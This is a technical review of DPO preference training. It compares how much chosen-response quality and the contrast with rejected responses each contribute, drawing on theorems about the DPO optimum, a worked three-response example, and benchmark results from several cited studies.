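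Pan and colleagues describe DPO as "quality anchoring", in which the model mostly learns what good chosen responses are like. They support this with theorems about DPO's optimum and a comparison with SFT. The experiments alone don't establish it, because better chosen responses also change how the two responses in each pair differ, so a model that learned only from contrast could benefit from them too.

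### How far the result extends

The gains of 0.8 and 1.4 points from a wider gap could be chance, but gains of 7 points or more almost certainly aren't. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports standard errors between 0.4 and 1.8 points for AlpacaEval 2 results on other models. Averaging three runs reduces the error from training and sampling, but not the error from the benchmark having only 805 prompts.

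LC-AE2 is also the benchmark most likely to favor chosen quality. The reward model and the benchmark's judge both predict which answer a person would prefer, so a model trained on answers that one scores highly will tend to score well with the other. Pan and colleagues also used four benchmarks with more objective scoring: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school math problems) and IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check). In the tier experiment on UltraFeedback, chosen quality had a much smaller advantage on these four.

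| Benchmark | Gain from better chosen (low to best) | Per unit | Gain from worse rejected (high to worst) | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-AE2 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 3.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| IFEval | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Per unit of reward score, chosen quality matters five times as much as rejected quality on LC-AE2, about twice as much on TruthfulQA and MMLU, and no more on GSM8K and IFEval. The crossed datasets give more support to the original conclusion. There, pairing better chosen responses with the same rejected ones raised IFEval by 2.3 and 2.8 points and GSM8K by 0.5 and 2.5. Making the rejected responses worse added less than a point to IFEval and slightly lowered GSM8K. The two experiments give conflicting results on these benchmarks, but the differences are small enough that noise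 could explain the conflict.

DPO did not always help. Training on any of the Open Assistant datasets lowered the IFEval score from its initial 74.3. The score fell less when the chosen responses were better, to 72.3 with "best over worst" compared with 66.5 with "low over worst".

All of these figures rely on one reward model's scores for quality. To defend that choice, Pan and colleagues tested 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a judge model disagreed about which response was better, and DPO worked better with the reward model's choices. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with the same reward model and the same starting model. It used Llama 3.1 70B to score each response from 0 to 9, and DPO on pairs built from those scores beat DPO on pairs built from the reward model's scores on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. The reward model led a leaderboard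 for predicting preferences at the time, while Llama ranked 40th, so rank on that leaderboard is a poor guide to how useful a scorer is for building DPO data.

### Adding the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues also tested on-policy responses, which are written by the model being trained. For 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback prompts, the starting model wrote eight answers and the reward model picked the best one to use in the pair.

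| Chosen tier | On-policy share | LC-AE2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Best | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Medium | 0% | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Medium | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Medium | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

The fourth row comes from the tier experiment. The paper's table of mixing results gives 25.8 for this row, but its results on all five benchmarks match those for "low over worst", while its chosen score belongs to the medium tier. Compared with the matching baseline, on-policy responses raised LC-AE2 by up to 4.9 points when the chosen responses were the best ones and by at most 1.0 when they were of medium quality.

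Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. The LC-AE2 results fit that conclusion, but on GSM8K the corrected gains are about the same at both levels of quality, up to 1.4 points. TruthfulQA scores fell by about 2 points at both levels, so the benefit did not extend to every benchmark.

The 4.9-point gain is surprising because the paper describes the new responses as rejected responses, and its data appendix says that datasets with the same level of chosen quality share the same chosen responses. If so, changing the rejected responses in a tenth of the pairs affected LC-AE2 more than varying the rejected tier across its whole range, which made a difference of only 2.9 points. The source of a rejected response might then matter more than its score. But the paper's algorithm also makes an on-policy answer the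 chosen response whenever it outscores the existing one, so part of the gain could come from better chosen responses.

He and colleagues found that pairing an on-policy response with one from another model helps only if either can be the chosen response. Such pairs beat pairs made entirely of other models' responses by 1.38 points on average, and entirely on-policy pairs by 2.56. When the on-policy response was always the rejected one, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9, below the model's score of 16.9 before DPO. When it was always the chosen one, the average was 23.4. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognize the source of a response instead of its quality. A 10% share probably doesn't give the model a reliable enough pattern for that.

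### Support and disputes

In *AIR*, which appeared a few months before Pan and colleagues' paper, He and colleagues also tested chosen quality and the gap separately. They collected responses from 17 open models and sampled about 30,000 pairs for each experiment. They compared pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, with a similar mix of gaps in both groups. Models trained on the higher-scoring pairs did 9.35 points better on average, 9.22 better on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 better on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts. The response scores came from a different kind of judge than Pan and colleagues' reward model, so their main result is less likely to be a quirk of that model.

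Improving an ordinary dataset of 14,000 pairs one step at a time produced a much smaller gain. Requiring moderate gaps raised the average from 42.15 to 42.60, and then requiring high chosen scores raised it to 43.96. This smaller gain is a better guide to what a developer can expect, since most ordinary pairs don't have chosen responses as weak as those in the low-scoring group.

The comparison in *AIR* has the same limitation as the constant-gap comparison above, because better chosen responses came with better rejected ones. Sorting pairs by score, as *AIR* did, can also change which prompts are in the data, a problem Pan and colleagues avoided. This matters because a clear prompt tends to get better answers of every kind. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sampled several answers to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts and found that the better prompts had higher-scoring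 best and worst answers.

They then used GPT-4o to rewrite prompts that had produced a weak answer, and sampled new responses. DPO on the resulting pairs brought Llama 3 8B to 18.8 on LC-AE2, compared with 11.9 for the original prompts. Mistral 7B improved less, from 13.0 to 14.6. Dropping weak examples instead of rewriting their prompts made Llama worse than no filtering, whether the filter used reward scores (9.0) or the R.I.P. criteria (8.6). Some of the apparent benefit of good chosen responses in *AIR* may therefore come from good prompts.

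The studies disagree more about the gap. He and colleagues found that gaps of 2 or 3 points on their scale beat gaps of 1 by 1.29 points on average, and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found that the widest gaps gave the best AlpacaEval 2 results. Yu and colleagues, in R.I.P., got the best results with small gaps. None of these comparisons kept the chosen responses the same, so each "wide gap" group is a different mixture of better chosen responses, worse rejected responses and different prompts, and it isn't surprising that the results conflict.

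Pang and colleagues also dispute the importance of absolute quality. They selected 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same high score, and another 2,000 in which both had the same low score. Llama 3 8B scored 2.68 on LC-AE2 after DPO on the high-quality pairs and 2.88 after DPO on the low-quality pairs. Mistral 7B scored 4.20 and 3.27, respectively. They conclude that absolute quality helps slightly, but much less than the score difference does.

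This test was too weak to seriously challenge Pan and colleagues, even though the high-quality pairs should have won clearly if the straight-line model above still held at a gap of zero. When two responses have the same score, the label contains no information about which is better, and DPO pushes the model away from a response that is just as good as the one it pulls the model towards. At the paper's usual batch size of 128, 2,000 pairs provide only about 16 updates per epoch, compared with about 2,600 over the two epochs of Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs. Llama had scored 3.73 before DPO, so neither set of pairs improved it.

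## Does the mathematics of DPO make the chosen responses a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues support their experiments with three theorems and conclude from them that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. They consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses after DPO than the chosen ones it trained on. The mathematics supports this in one setting, where the rejected responses always come from the current version of the model. With an ordinary fixed dataset and a typical β, the same mathematics allows the trained model to write far better responses than the average chosen one.

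### The optimum for a fixed dataset

Consider a single prompt, and let $p_c(y)$ and $p_r(y)$ be the probabilities of response $y$ appearing as the chosen and as the rejected response. The first theorem assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. It also assumes an unrestricted policy, which means that the model's probabilities can take any values that sum to one. The DPO loss is then lowest when

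$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_c(y)}{p_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the values on the right still need rescaling so that they sum to one.

Pan and colleagues prove this by differentiating the loss with respect to each response's probability. An earlier and simpler proof comes from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, who needed a special case of the formula. Take any two responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occur with probability $p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$, and pairs with the opposite label occur with probability $p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. If $m$ is the margin of $a$ over $b$, the two kinds of pair together contribute

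$$-\,p_c(a)\,p_r(b)\log\sigma(m)\;-\;p_c(b)\,p_r(a)\log\sigma(-m)$$

to the loss. This is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the share of these pairs in which $a$ is the chosen response, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(b)\,p_r(a)} = \log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}$$

The margin is also $\beta\,[\,g(a) - g(b)\,]$, where $g$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Setting $g(y)$ to $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_c(y)}{p_r(y)}$ plus a constant therefore gives every pair its ideal margin, and no policy can do better. Adding $g(y)$ to the reference log-probability and exponentiating gives the theorem.

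Pan and colleagues also show that RLHF would produce the same policy if its reward were $\log(p_c(y)/p_r(y))$, which measures how much more common a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This reward depends on contrast as much as on the chosen responses themselves. A response could make up most of the chosen data and still get a reward of zero if it were just as common in the rejected data.

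Pan and colleagues illustrate the ceiling by setting β to 1 and taking the rejected responses from the reference model. Then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_r$ cancel, and the optimum is exactly the chosen distribution. But they also note that developers often use a β between 0.03 and 0.1. Their own experiments used 0.1, which makes the exponent 1/β equal to 10 instead of 1.

### An example with three responses

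Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with qualities of 3, 2 and 1. The rejected responses come from the reference model, and the chosen ones are somewhat better.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rejected | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Chosen | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
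| DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 2.97 |

A is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, B is 1.2 times as common, and C is half as common. With β = 0.1, the formula raises these ratios to the tenth power, giving about 1,000, 6 and 0.001. The optimal policy puts 97% of the probability on A, although A makes up only a fifth of the chosen data. The policy's average quality is 2.97, compared with 2.00 for the chosen responses. In this example, the policy can therefore exceed the average chosen response but not the best response in the data.

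The optimum favors A because A has the highest ratio, which depends on the rejected responses too. If the reference and chosen distributions stay the same but the rejected responses are A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the ratios become 1, 3 and 1/3. At β = 0.1, nearly all the probability then goes to B, and the average quality of the optimum falls to 2.00. This happens even though the quality gap has widened, since the rejected responses are now slightly worse on average (1.6 instead of 1.7). Pan and colleagues use the same formula to argue that rejected quality may not matter much, because two rejected distributions that differ only where chosen responses are rare can lead to similar results. This holds for such distributions but not in general.

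*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works out the opposite case, in which the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the reference model. For any target policy $\pi^*$, DPO reaches that target if the rejected responses follow

$$p_r(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

In the three-response example, suppose the target probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which give an average quality of 2.89. At β = 0.1, the formula gives rejected probabilities of about 0.064, 0.474 and 0.462. The chosen responses then average 1.70, the same as the reference model's average, and the rejected ones average 1.60. In theory, this gap of 0.10 is enough to raise the model's average quality by 1.19.

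This would be very hard to achieve with real data for a single prompt. The result relies on A being 10% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones, and with 100 samples of each, that difference would be smaller than its standard error. A small β amplifies such sampling errors as much as real differences. Real datasets usually have only one pair per prompt, so the model has to learn what distinguishes chosen from rejected responses across many prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

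### When the formula doesn't apply

With one pair per prompt, the chosen text almost never appears as a rejected response to the same prompt. Its ratio is then infinite, and the formula no longer determines a single policy. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives an example in which a model assigns the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one a probability of zero. This minimizes the DPO loss just as well as giving the chosen response a probability of 1, and the loss doesn't restrict which other responses get the remaining 0.9.

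Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general version. Two of them also worked on Pan and colleagues' paper, so the two analyses aren't fully independent. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between responses that appear in the data. Any optimal policy therefore stays optimal if the probabilities of all those responses shrink by the same factor and the freed probability goes to absent responses, however it is divided among them. The new policy's responses could be much better than every chosen response, or mostly gibberish. RLHF's objective doesn't allow this, because its penalty for leaving the reference model applies to everything the model might write.

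The independence assumption often fails too. In a typical dataset, both responses come from the same source and a rater then picks the better one, so whether a response is chosen depends on its rival. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives a version of the result that doesn't need independent draws:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

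Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$. If raters prefer $a$ 60% of the time, the preference odds are 1.5. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the reference odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

This version assumes that the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response one consistent score. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the optimum then doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, provided that every response can appear. If the preferences don't fit the model, for example because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the optimum generally has no simple formula. It matches only each response's average win rate against the responses it competes with, so it depends on how the responses are sampled.

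Applying this to A, B and C further weakens the case for a ceiling. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with the qualities as scores. The chosen responses then have an average quality of 1.88, while the optimum averages 2.14 at β = 1 and almost exactly 3 at β = 0.1. So with ordinary labeled pairs, DPO's optimum can exceed the average chosen response even at the value of β that Pan and colleagues used to illustrate the ceiling. Their independent-draws formula would give 2.10 instead of 2.14 at β = 1, so assuming independent draws makes little difference in this case.

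### Can DPO promote responses that are missing from the data?

Pan and colleagues argue in their second theorem that if a good response never appears in the data, gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged.

The proof treats the gain $g(y)$ of every response as a separate number that training can adjust. The change in that number after one step is proportional to

(how often $y$ appears) × (its actual win rate − the win rate the model implies)

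where both win rates are averages over the responses that $y$ competes with. For an absent response, the first factor is zero and nothing changes. For the others, the model's implied win rate is one half at the start of training, because every margin is zero. A response therefore gains at first if it wins more than half of its comparisons. A mediocre response gains if its rivals are mostly worse, and a good response loses if its rivals are mostly better.

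The coverage result is not quite right even for a simple table of probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.6, and an absent one 0.2. A step that raises the chosen response's unnormalized log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount takes more probability from the rejected response than it gives to the chosen one. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one then raises the absent response to 0.207. This doesn't favor good responses, though, because it raises all absent responses by the same proportion.

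In a neural network the theorem fails more seriously, because changing the parameters for one response also affects others. Kim and colleagues tested this by taking one gradient step on a single preference pair. The chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, while unrelated responses barely changed, as the theory predicts. But a response that wasn't in the data, similar in meaning to the chosen one, also became noticeably more probable.

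DPO would be almost useless without this effect. Benchmark questions and their answers are mostly absent from the training data, so if the coverage theorem held literally for language models, DPO would leave benchmark scores unchanged. But Pan and colleagues found large gains in their own experiments.

Generalization could also take a model past the best response in its data. If the chosen responses are usually more precise than the rejected ones, the model may become more precise in general, even on prompts where no example was very precise. Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where comparisons between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. But generalization doesn't always help. When Kim and colleagues took a training step on a whole dataset instead of a single pair, many chosen responses became less probable. They attribute this drop, called likelihood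 displacement, partly to overlap in meaning between responses.

### When the rejected responses come from the current model

The strongest theoretical case for a ceiling is the third theorem of Pan and colleagues. It covers what they call online DPO, where the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained writes new rejected responses throughout training. They show that this approximately reduces to SFT on the chosen responses.

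The gradient of the DPO loss is the average of $-\beta w\,(s_c - s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are again the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. For small margins, the weight $w$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4}$. If we keep only the first term of the weight, the gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,E[s_c] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,E[s_r]$$

where $E$ denotes an average. The rejected responses are samples from the model itself, so

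$$E[s_r] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Lowering the probability of one sample raises the others, and over all samples these effects cancel. What remains is the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. The next term in the weight adds a pull back toward the reference model, so that

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

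KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A correction of the same order as the pull also slightly changes how strongly each chosen response pulls the model. Pan and colleagues absorb this correction into the coefficient on the SFT term.

The approximation is accurate only when margins are small, and a small β doesn't guarantee that, because the probabilities can move further. At a margin of 2, the true weight is 0.12, while the approximation gives zero.

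The formula for the optimum gives a way to check the conclusion without assuming small margins. Online DPO can come to rest only at a policy that is optimal against its own samples. Substituting $\pi$ for $p_r$ in the formula and solving gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\;p_c(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

With β = 0.1, this is very close to the chosen distribution. In the three-response example, its average quality is 1.97, slightly below the chosen average of 2.00. With the same chosen responses and β, frozen rejected responses from the reference model gave 2.97. For an unrestricted policy, refreshing the rejected responses creates the ceiling, because the contrast between chosen and rejected responses disappears as the model approaches the chosen distribution.

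Pan and colleagues tested the theorem by training their Tülu model on the best available response to each prompt, with either SFT or online DPO. The last row of this table comes from their earlier experiment, which had the same chosen responses but always used the worst available response as the rejected one.

| UltraFeedback training | LC-AE2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
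| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT and online DPO gave similar results, as the theorem predicts. They were also close on Open Assistant, where SFT scored 18.7 on LC-AE2 and online DPO scored 19.0. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets, so the rejected responses may have helped a little.

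Ordinary DPO with fixed rejected responses beat SFT on all five benchmarks, by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA and more than 3 on MMLU and IFEval. The comparison isn't clean, because SFT's learning rate was twice as high. Still, it gives little reason to extend the SFT result from online DPO to DPO in general, as Pan and colleagues do when they describe DPO as learning mainly from the chosen responses.

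### Self-play fine-tuning

A year before that test, Chen, Deng and colleagues had used a very similar setup and found a large advantage over SFT. Their method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), needs only an ordinary SFT dataset. In each round, the current model writes an answer to every prompt. The dataset's answer is the chosen response, and the model's is the rejected one. The model trained on these pairs then becomes the reference model and writes the rejected responses for the next round. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit that includes SPIN, notes that SPIN's loss is identical to DPO's.

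SPIN started from a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset generated with OpenAI's models. It reused 50,000 of those prompts with their answers. The average below covers the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
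| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

More SFT made the model slightly worse, while one round of SPIN raised its average score by 2.66 points using a quarter of the same data. This seems to contradict the theorem that online DPO is approximately SFT, but two differences could explain the discrepancy.

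First, SPIN refreshes the rejected responses only once per round. At the first training step they come from the current model, so their average push is zero. Once the model has changed, they come from an older version of it, and their average push is no longer zero. Each round is therefore closer to the setting of the fixed-dataset theorem, where the optimum can exceed the chosen average.

The second difference is how much the model could still learn by imitation. SPIN's starting model had already trained on the chosen responses, so further SFT could do little to improve it. In Pan and colleagues' test, the prompts were new to the model, and SFT nearly tripled its LC-AE2 score. SPIN is good evidence that contrast can keep improving a model on the same dataset after SFT has stopped helping. It doesn't show that a model can surpass its chosen responses, because Chen, Deng and colleagues never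 scored those responses on the same benchmarks.

They accept that there is a ceiling. They prove that once the model's distribution matches the data, SPIN has nothing left to change, and they list this as a limitation. But their formula for a single round doesn't guarantee that the process gets there. When the previous model supplies both the reference and the rejected responses, the optimum of the next round is

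$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_c(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the difference between the model's and the data's log-odds by $1 - 1/\beta$. At β = 0.1, which Chen, Deng and colleagues used for the first three rounds, this factor is −9, so the model would overshoot the data by more each time. In the three-response example, the first round puts 97% of the probability on A, and the second puts nearly all of it on C, the worst response. The process converges only if β is above 0.5. Chen, Deng and colleagues raised β to 5 in the last round, which makes the factor 0.8.

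This did not happen in practice. The average score rose in every round, presumably because two epochs at a small learning rate left the model far from each round's optimum. Any argument based on DPO's optimum therefore calls for caution, including the argument that the optimum can far exceed the average chosen response.

### What better samples change

The ceiling rises if the chosen responses improve along with the model. Chen, He and colleagues analyze training in rounds where the model writes both responses and raters pick the better one. They mainly study a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization, but prove parallel results for DPO. If the raters' preferences form a consistent ranking and each new model becomes the next reference, the model eventually puts almost all its probability on the best available response. Its output is then better than the average of its earlier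 chosen responses, but has almost no variety. If the preferences are cyclical, the model can keep switching between responses indefinitely. They found both patterns in simulations based on human ratings of four responses per prompt, but did not train a language model.

Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for a much simpler model, in which each response is a single number and its reward falls with the square of its distance from a target. The model's responses follow a bell curve, and both responses in every pair come from the current model. After $t$ rounds of DPO, the distance between the center of the curve and the target has shrunk to

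$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

of its original value, where $\sigma_0$ is the initial spread of the responses. Suppose β is 0.1, the spread is 1, and the center starts 3 units from the target. The better of two samples is on average about 2.4 units away, but after one round the center is only 0.14 units away. The model can go this far past its chosen responses because a bell curve covers every number, including the target, and because the proof assumes unlimited data.

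Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests that chosen quality matters so much in experiments because better samples help the model learn faster. They compare ordinary sampling with a method that replaces one of the two responses with the best of several. When the model is far from the target, the second method makes the loss more sharply curved and allows larger gradients, both of which usually speed up training. Close to the target, it reduces the curvature by at least a quarter. Under Bradley–Terry preferences with full coverage, neither method changes the optimum. Real training runs stop long before the optimum, so good chosen responses could greatly affect the result without setting a ceiling.

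Their experiment with a language model gives only modest support for this. They started from the same Tülu model as Pan and colleagues and trained one version on the original UltraFeedback pairs. For a second version, they replaced the chosen responses with the starting model's own best samples, as ranked by a reward model. The second version won 52.7% of comparisons against the first. They then trained the second version further on its own best samples, and the resulting model won 52.1% of comparisons against the second version and 58.6% against the first. If the judgments followed the Bradley–Terry model, the two smaller win rates would imply that the final model beats the first version only 54.8% of the time, so the results are probably noisy by several points. The final model had also trained for an extra round, so better data may not account for its whole lead.

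## How much does the rejected response matter when the chosen one is fixed?

When Pan and colleagues always used the best available response as the chosen one and varied only the rejected one, LC-AE2 scores changed by at most 2.9 points. Other studies with fixed chosen responses found differences of up to 20 points, and training with some rejected responses left the model worse than it was before DPO.

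### Wrong answers from smaller models

The largest of these studies concerns distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's answers. Developers often use the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. Cai and colleagues tested whether the student is a good source of rejected responses.

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each went through SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 coding problems, then one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1 on 24,248 new problems. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o program that passed its tests, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one. The runs differed only in which model wrote the rejected program: a smaller Qwen model, the student before SFT, or the student after SFT, which is also DPO's reference model.

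The table gives the percentage of sampled programs that passed, with four samples for each of 5,000 held-out problems.

| Student | Before DPO | More SFT on the chosen responses | DPO, rejected from student after SFT | DPO, rejected from student before SFT | DPO, rejected from smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
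| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

All 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model beat both of the student's own sources. The best source beat the worst by 5.8 points for the 7B student and by about 2.5 points for the two largest students.

The SFT column shows whether the rejected responses helped or hurt. For the 14B student, training with the best rejected responses scored 1.7 points above further SFT, and training with the worst scored 2.7 points below it. More than half of the 4.4-point gap therefore came from harm done by the worst responses. At 72B, none of the rejected responses did harm, and the best source scored 2.5 points above further SFT.

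The damage was mostly to reliability. The 14B student solved 73.7% of problems at least once in four tries when its own post-SFT answers were the rejected responses, about the same as with the smaller models' answers (73.1–74.0%). When the 72B student gave only its most probable answer, it scored between 68.0 and 68.6 whichever source the rejected responses came from.

The results in mathematics were less consistent. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 72B student scored 91.8% with its own wrong answers and slightly lower with those from three of the four smaller Qwen models. The 14B student did benefit from other models' answers. It scored about 81% with its own, 82.0–83.2% with those from smaller Qwen models, and up to 84.6% with those from Llama models.

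### How much of the effect depends on the particular mistake?

Cai and colleagues then took one good smaller source for each student and removed information from its rejected programs step by step. They paired each program with a different problem, then shuffled its tokens, and finally replaced it with gibberish of the same length.

| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
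| None (more SFT) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled program for another problem | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Program for another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Wrong program for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

At least about half of the advantage over gibberish remained when the rejected program answered a different problem. That part of the advantage can't come from learning why a particular solution fails, so it must come from something more general about the rejected code, possibly including the style of the model that wrote it.

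The student also tended to do better when a source's rejected answers were less probable under the reference model. The correlation between probability and performance was between −0.75 and −0.97 across the four student sizes. To test this directly, the researchers sampled eight wrong programs per problem from each source and selected either improbable or probable ones, matched for length and for the share of tests they passed. The improbable programs gave better results for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

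This seems to conflict with work that favors near misses. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that models learn more from nearly correct answers than from random wrong ones, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. But a plausible mistake need not be one the student would probably make. The coding results are compatible with preferring plausible mistakes to random text, provided the student wouldn't often write those mistakes itself.

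### How bad should the rejected response be?

Open-ended conversation has no pass-or-fail test, so developers usually rank sampled responses with a reward model. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a Llama 2 7B model and used the best as the chosen response. The rejected response was either the worst answer or a random one of the other 15. The prompts came from Anthropic's HH dialogues and from WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers. MT-Bench is a GPT-4 rating out of 10, and AlpacaEval is a win rate against an older model.

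| Training | HH, MT-Bench | HH, AlpacaEval | WebGPT, MT-Bench | WebGPT, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| SFT on the best answer | 4.84 | 60.2 | 5.15 | 68.2 |
| DPO, best over random | 5.07 | 70.0 | 5.04 | 69.9 |
| DPO, best over worst | 5.34 | 72.5 | 5.24 | 69.2 |

Rejecting the worst answer gave higher MT-Bench scores on both datasets than rejecting a random one, which left the model slightly below its starting point. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random answer is sometimes a good one, which makes the training signal noisy. AlpacaEval gives little support for rejecting the worst answer, since the order reverses on WebGPT and neither dataset's difference exceeds the standard errors of about 2.6 points. Their recommended method, which keeps every pair with a wide enough gap, did better still, but it also changes the chosen responses and usually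 adds pairs.

With many more samples, the worst answer stops being a good choice. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 400 answers per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their reward scores. They then picked rejected responses at fixed distances from the mean. These are the LC-AE2 scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct when the chosen response was always the best of 400:

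| Rejected response | LC-AE2 |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4 |

With the same chosen responses, the model's score therefore ranged from 28.4 to 49.1. (It was 23.8 before DPO. The paper's table for this experiment prints 16.6, which is a different model's score.) But the score changes by less than a point when the rejected response is between the mean and two standard deviations below it. This may explain why Pan and colleagues found such a small effect. They had only five responses per prompt, and the worst of five is typically a little over one standard deviation below the mean, if response scores follow a bell curve. They also used β = 0.1, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a much looser 0.01 for this model.

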